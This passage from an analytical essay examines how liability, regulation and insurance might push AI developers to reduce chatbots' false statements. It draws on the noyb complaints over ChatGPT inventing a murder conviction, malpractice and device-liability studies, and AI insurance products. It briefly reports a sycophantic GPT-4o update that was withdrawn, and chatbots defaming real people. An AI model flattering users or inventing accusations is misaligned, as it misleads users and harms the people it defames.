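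In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, complained that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. Blocking prompts is a poor substitute for correcting a birth date, because the person may want people to find the right one.

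The second complaint concerned a much more serious error. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual whom ChatGPT had described as a child murderer serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, ChatGPT mixed the invented crime with real details that identified him, which would have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

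ChatGPT had stopped telling this story by the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that noyb credited an update that let the chatbot search the internet for people it was asked about. OpenAI made the same point to Euronews (2025). Search is a more general fix than a name filter because it can supply missing facts about people who have never complained. But OpenAI added it before Holmen's complaint, so that complaint cannot have caused the change. Search also doesn't remove the model's reward for guessing, and it helps little when the internet contains almost nothing about a person.

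Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in the country for about a month in spring 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers. To resume the service, OpenAI let people request the erasure of inaccurate information, but said correcting the errors was technically impossible. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about unreliable answers was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The task force took a stricter view of disclaimers than the Georgia court did in *Walters*.

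The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The authority publicly cited a data breach, the legal basis for training, poor transparency and missing age checks, so the fine gave OpenAI little direct reason to make ChatGPT more accurate.

### Law, competition and embarrassment

These episodes include no documented case of a developer retraining a model to make fewer false statements because someone brought a legal claim. Google's summaries about the Munich publishers changed after the publishers complained, but nothing indicates that its other summaries improved. Keene alleges that Google repeated a false claim about him a year after his first complaint.

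Companies have made broader changes after lawsuits over deaths. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's family sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, a year after Megan Garcia's suit. These changes protected users who had never complained, but they restricted who could use the chatbots and how, rather than making answers more accurate. A child's death attracts far more attention than a roofer's lost contract, and newspapers and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

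Developers also change their models without any legal threat. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because of users' reactions. Top scores on Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark rose sharply within about a year, even though American courts gave developers little reason to fear damages for false statements. Competition is a more likely explanation than liability for much of that improvement, but it works best for errors that customers measure, and no popular ranking yet compares how often models invent criminal convictions.

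A better test would compare places where the law changed with places where it did not. Researchers could search for the same thousand firms from Germany and from a country with weaker liability, before and after a ruling like Munich's. The law would be the more likely cause if false accusations fell only in Germany, whereas competition or general technical progress would be more likely if they fell by the same amount in both countries. Researchers would also have to count the summaries that Google stopped showing, because withdrawing a summary removes its errors without making the AI more accurate.

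### Raising the standard for doctors

Economists have used this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, to study medical malpractice. Courts usually judge doctors by professional custom. Many American states once looked only at local custom, so a doctor in an area with poor care could meet the legal standard by giving poor care. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) studied a period in which roughly 16 states switched to a national standard.

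The switch raised the legal standard in states with worse care than average and lowered it in states with better care. Other states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what a careless doctor might have to pay but did not change the standard. Comparing the two changes therefore separates the effect of the standard from the effect of the penalty. Frakes and Jena's 2015 draft likens this distinction to the difference between changing a speed limit and changing the fine for speeding.

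The table gives the draft's basic estimates, from hospital records for 1977 to 2005. A negative number means fewer bad outcomes. The draft reports changes in logarithms as if they were percentages, which overstates the larger falls, so the table converts them to actual percentage changes.

| Measure | After a higher standard, in states that began with poor care | After a cap on damages |
|---|---|---|
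| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7.3% | +0.8% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −42.0% | −0.5% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −32.7% | −7.5% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −33.2% | −4.8% |

The higher standard appears to have improved care considerably, while the caps did no clear harm. When the draft adjusts for each state's own trend, the effects on avoidable admissions and delivery complications remain, but those on deaths and mothers' injuries are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The published abstract states only that quality "may improve" after such reforms. Care did not clearly worsen in states where the national rule lowered the standard.

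The draft suggests that caps have a weak effect because a standard based on custom mostly requires what doctors already do, so a smaller penalty changes little. But the weak effect is disputed. Zabinski and Black's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*, compared five states that adopted caps in the 2000s with states that did not. It found that caps were associated with more preventable adverse events in hospitals, so the size of the penalty may matter.

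The effect of changing the standard is the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that if courts followed *The T.J. Hooper* instead of deferring to industry custom, the least careful developers would have to catch up. As in medicine, better practices already exist for them to copy.

The study cannshow whether negligence works better than strict liability, because doctors faced negligence under every rule it compares. The injured patients were also easier to find than the victims of chatbots. A patient with a birth injury usually knows about it, and the hospital records it, but a roofer falsely accused by a chatbot may never learn why customers stopped calling. A higher standard for AI would probably have less effect than the medical figures suggest unless someone counted the false accusations.

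### Does liability slow down innovation?

Developers often argue that liability will discourage them from building better systems. Evidence from medical devices suggests that the effect depends on who is liable and whether that party can make the product safer.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, examined how caps on damages affect firms that sell equipment to doctors. Doctors worried about lawsuits may avoid risky new devices, but they may also buy devices that help them prevent injuries. If the second effect is larger, protecting doctors from lawsuits will reduce demand for safer equipment.

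Data in Galasso and Luo's 2016 working paper suggest that, from 1985 to 2005, states with caps on malpractice damages had about 14% fewer medical-instrument patents than they would have had without them. Most of the fall came more than five years after a cap. It was much larger in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, and there was no such fall for non-medical measuring instruments. However, the caps had no significant effect on the most or least valuable patents, and patent counts don't show whether patients were safer.

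The doctor corresponds to the AI deployer, and the device maker to the developer. The result suggests that making a home-repair website liable for false accusations could lead developers to compete on accuracy, even if nobody sues them directly. But a website owner cannot easily tell which model invents fewer convictions, whereas a surgeon can inspect an instrument or read trials of it. Without that information, an owner who wants a safer model cannot reliably choose one.

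A second study, Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found the opposite effect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Injured patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek's polymer. DuPont and other suppliers responded by restricting sales to all implant makers. The study's online appendix reproduces a January 1993 letter in which DuPont told customers that the costs of doing business with implant makers had become unpredictable and excessive.

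Galasso and Luo measured the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). According to their 2019 draft, patenting of implants fell by 36% after 1990 compared with other medical devices. The draft excludes jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall affected devices that had not failed. American firms' implant patents also fell compared with those of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. DuPont's own innovation in polymers did not suffer, because implants were a small part of its business.

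In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later, though the draft presents this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect. The draft estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, a figure that does not account for any benefit from fewer product failures.

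A company that sells access to a general-purpose model could behave like DuPont. If background checks brought in little money and many lawsuits, it might forbid customers to use its model for them, and a small firm with a careful background-check product would lose its supplier. The draft names AI as a field where this might happen. But the case for exempting DuPont does not apply to a developer whose model invents convictions. DuPont sold a raw material that someone else made into a defective implant, while the developer's model writes the false statement and often only the developer can retrain it. An exemption for the developer would be easier to justify if the deployer's instructions had caused the error.

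### What happens during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the makers themselves, using data on 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a large case was under way, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same product category. Such cases lasted about seven years on average. The drop among rivals in that category was about half as large. Applications recovered after the case ended, and there was no decline in other product categories or in patenting.

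The companies also filed more safety-related patents during litigation, and devices introduced during or after a case had fewer reported injuries and deaths. This suggests that lawsuits can push firms towards structural fixes. But the study had no data on how often doctors used each device, so a device could have had fewer reported injuries just because it was used less.

Firms may delay partly because they fear a redesign will help prove that the old product was defective, although they are also waiting for their cases to end and diverting staff and money to them. An AI developer could have the same fear, since Rule 407 keeps later fixes out of evidence only for some purposes. A seven-year delay would be especially harmful in AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year.

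The study also shows how much lawsuits depend on the information available to lawyers. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, usually publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it kept some reports for 100 product categories in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports predicted lawsuits, but when they controlled for the number of public reports, hidden reports did not predict them.

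False accusations by chatbots are mostly hidden in this sense, because the conversations are private. A public register of confirmed false accusations, with victims' names removed, could increase the enforcement share without changing liability rules. It would work only if others could add reports, because developers have little reason to report their own errors.

### Plans to prevent pollution

Environmental law offers a direct test of a process-based rule. In the 1990s, factories that used toxic chemicals in 14 American states had to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk, but they did not have to meet a particular target or use a particular method. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 factories with and without such a duty.

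Factories with the duty cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than factories without it. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means changing production so that it creates less waste. Source reduction is like a structural fix, whereas a filter on a chimney is like an output patch. Bennear's result is among the best evidence that requiring a company to examine its own process can lead it to the cause of a problem, even if the law sets no target.

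The state rules had an advantage that a similar rule for AI would lack. Large American factories already had to report their toxic releases in pounds to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so both managers and neighbours could see whether a plan had worked. If a law required AI developers to write plans for reducing false answers but not to publish error rates, nobody outside the company could see whether its plan had worked.

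Even published numbers need checking. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A factory might report more pollution because it has started counting properly. Similarly, a developer that starts looking for invented convictions will find more of them, and a regulator that punished the increase would discourage developers from looking.

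### Compliance on paper

A company may also write the plan and change nothing. Kim and Lyon found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased and might be no more than greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who cite this finding, therefore used mandatory reports in their study of a voluntary programme.

Employment law provides more direct evidence of how courts respond to such programmes. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of an anti-discrimination policy or complaints procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. In data from 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management,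 while making particular people responsible for results did much more.

An AI developer could similarly give a court a long safety policy, a list of completed reviews and certificates for staff training. A judge persuaded by these would be rewarding paperwork. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy but no launch test for it. A more useful process rule would name a person with the power to stop a launch and require that person to look at a specific result, such as the number of false accusations per thousand firms.

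The employment studies measured something easier to observe than false statements. A researcher can count the managers in a workplace, but nobody knows how many people wrongly believe that a roofer committed fraud. A court would therefore find it even harder to tell an effective AI accuracy programme from a cosmetic one, unless the law required the test.

### Insurance

Under an outcome-based rule, the law judges only the AI's answer, but insurers can still impose requirements on how the developer produces it. Before covering a developer for false accusations its AI makes, an insurer has to estimate how many claims it will pay, so it may ask for test results, require human review of risky answers, or refuse to cover some uses.

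Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. A home-repair website whose policy has this exclusion would have to pay the roofer from its own funds or buy separate cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for claims linked to any use of AI, intended for policies that protect directors and professionals.

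Other companies sell insurance against AI errors and test the system first. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. The policy covers only a decline in performance, so a chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would not trigger it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own standard, which includes tests for hallucinations. Munich Re has long offered similar guarantees after a technical review.

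Whether insurance improves accuracy depends on how the premium responds to the developer's choices. In the example from the economic theory, a filter costs $0.5 million and leaves $16 million of harm, while retraining costs $6 million and leaves $8 million. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and victims recover 80% of the harm. If an insurer covers all claims for a fixed premium, neither precaution lowers what the developer pays, so it has no financial reason to buy even the filter. If the premium equals the expected claims, it is $12.8 million with the filter and $6.4 million after retraining. Adding the cost of each precaution brings the totals to $13.3 million and $12.4 million, so retraining is cheaper.

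Medical malpractice insurers do not always price this way. Frakes and Jena note that a doctor's premium typically does not depend on the doctor's own claims record. Claims against any one doctor are too rare to reveal much about how careful that doctor is. An insurer covering a chatbot could learn more, because it can ask the chatbot thousands of questions before anyone sues.

But an insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, so it has no reason to charge for harm that never leads to a claim. In the earlier example where firms that notice and complain bring most of the claims, the developer expects to pay $4.8 million a year if it does nothing. A filter for those firms would reduce that to $0.8 million and retraining would reduce it to about $1.9 million, so the insurer would offer a larger discount for the filter.
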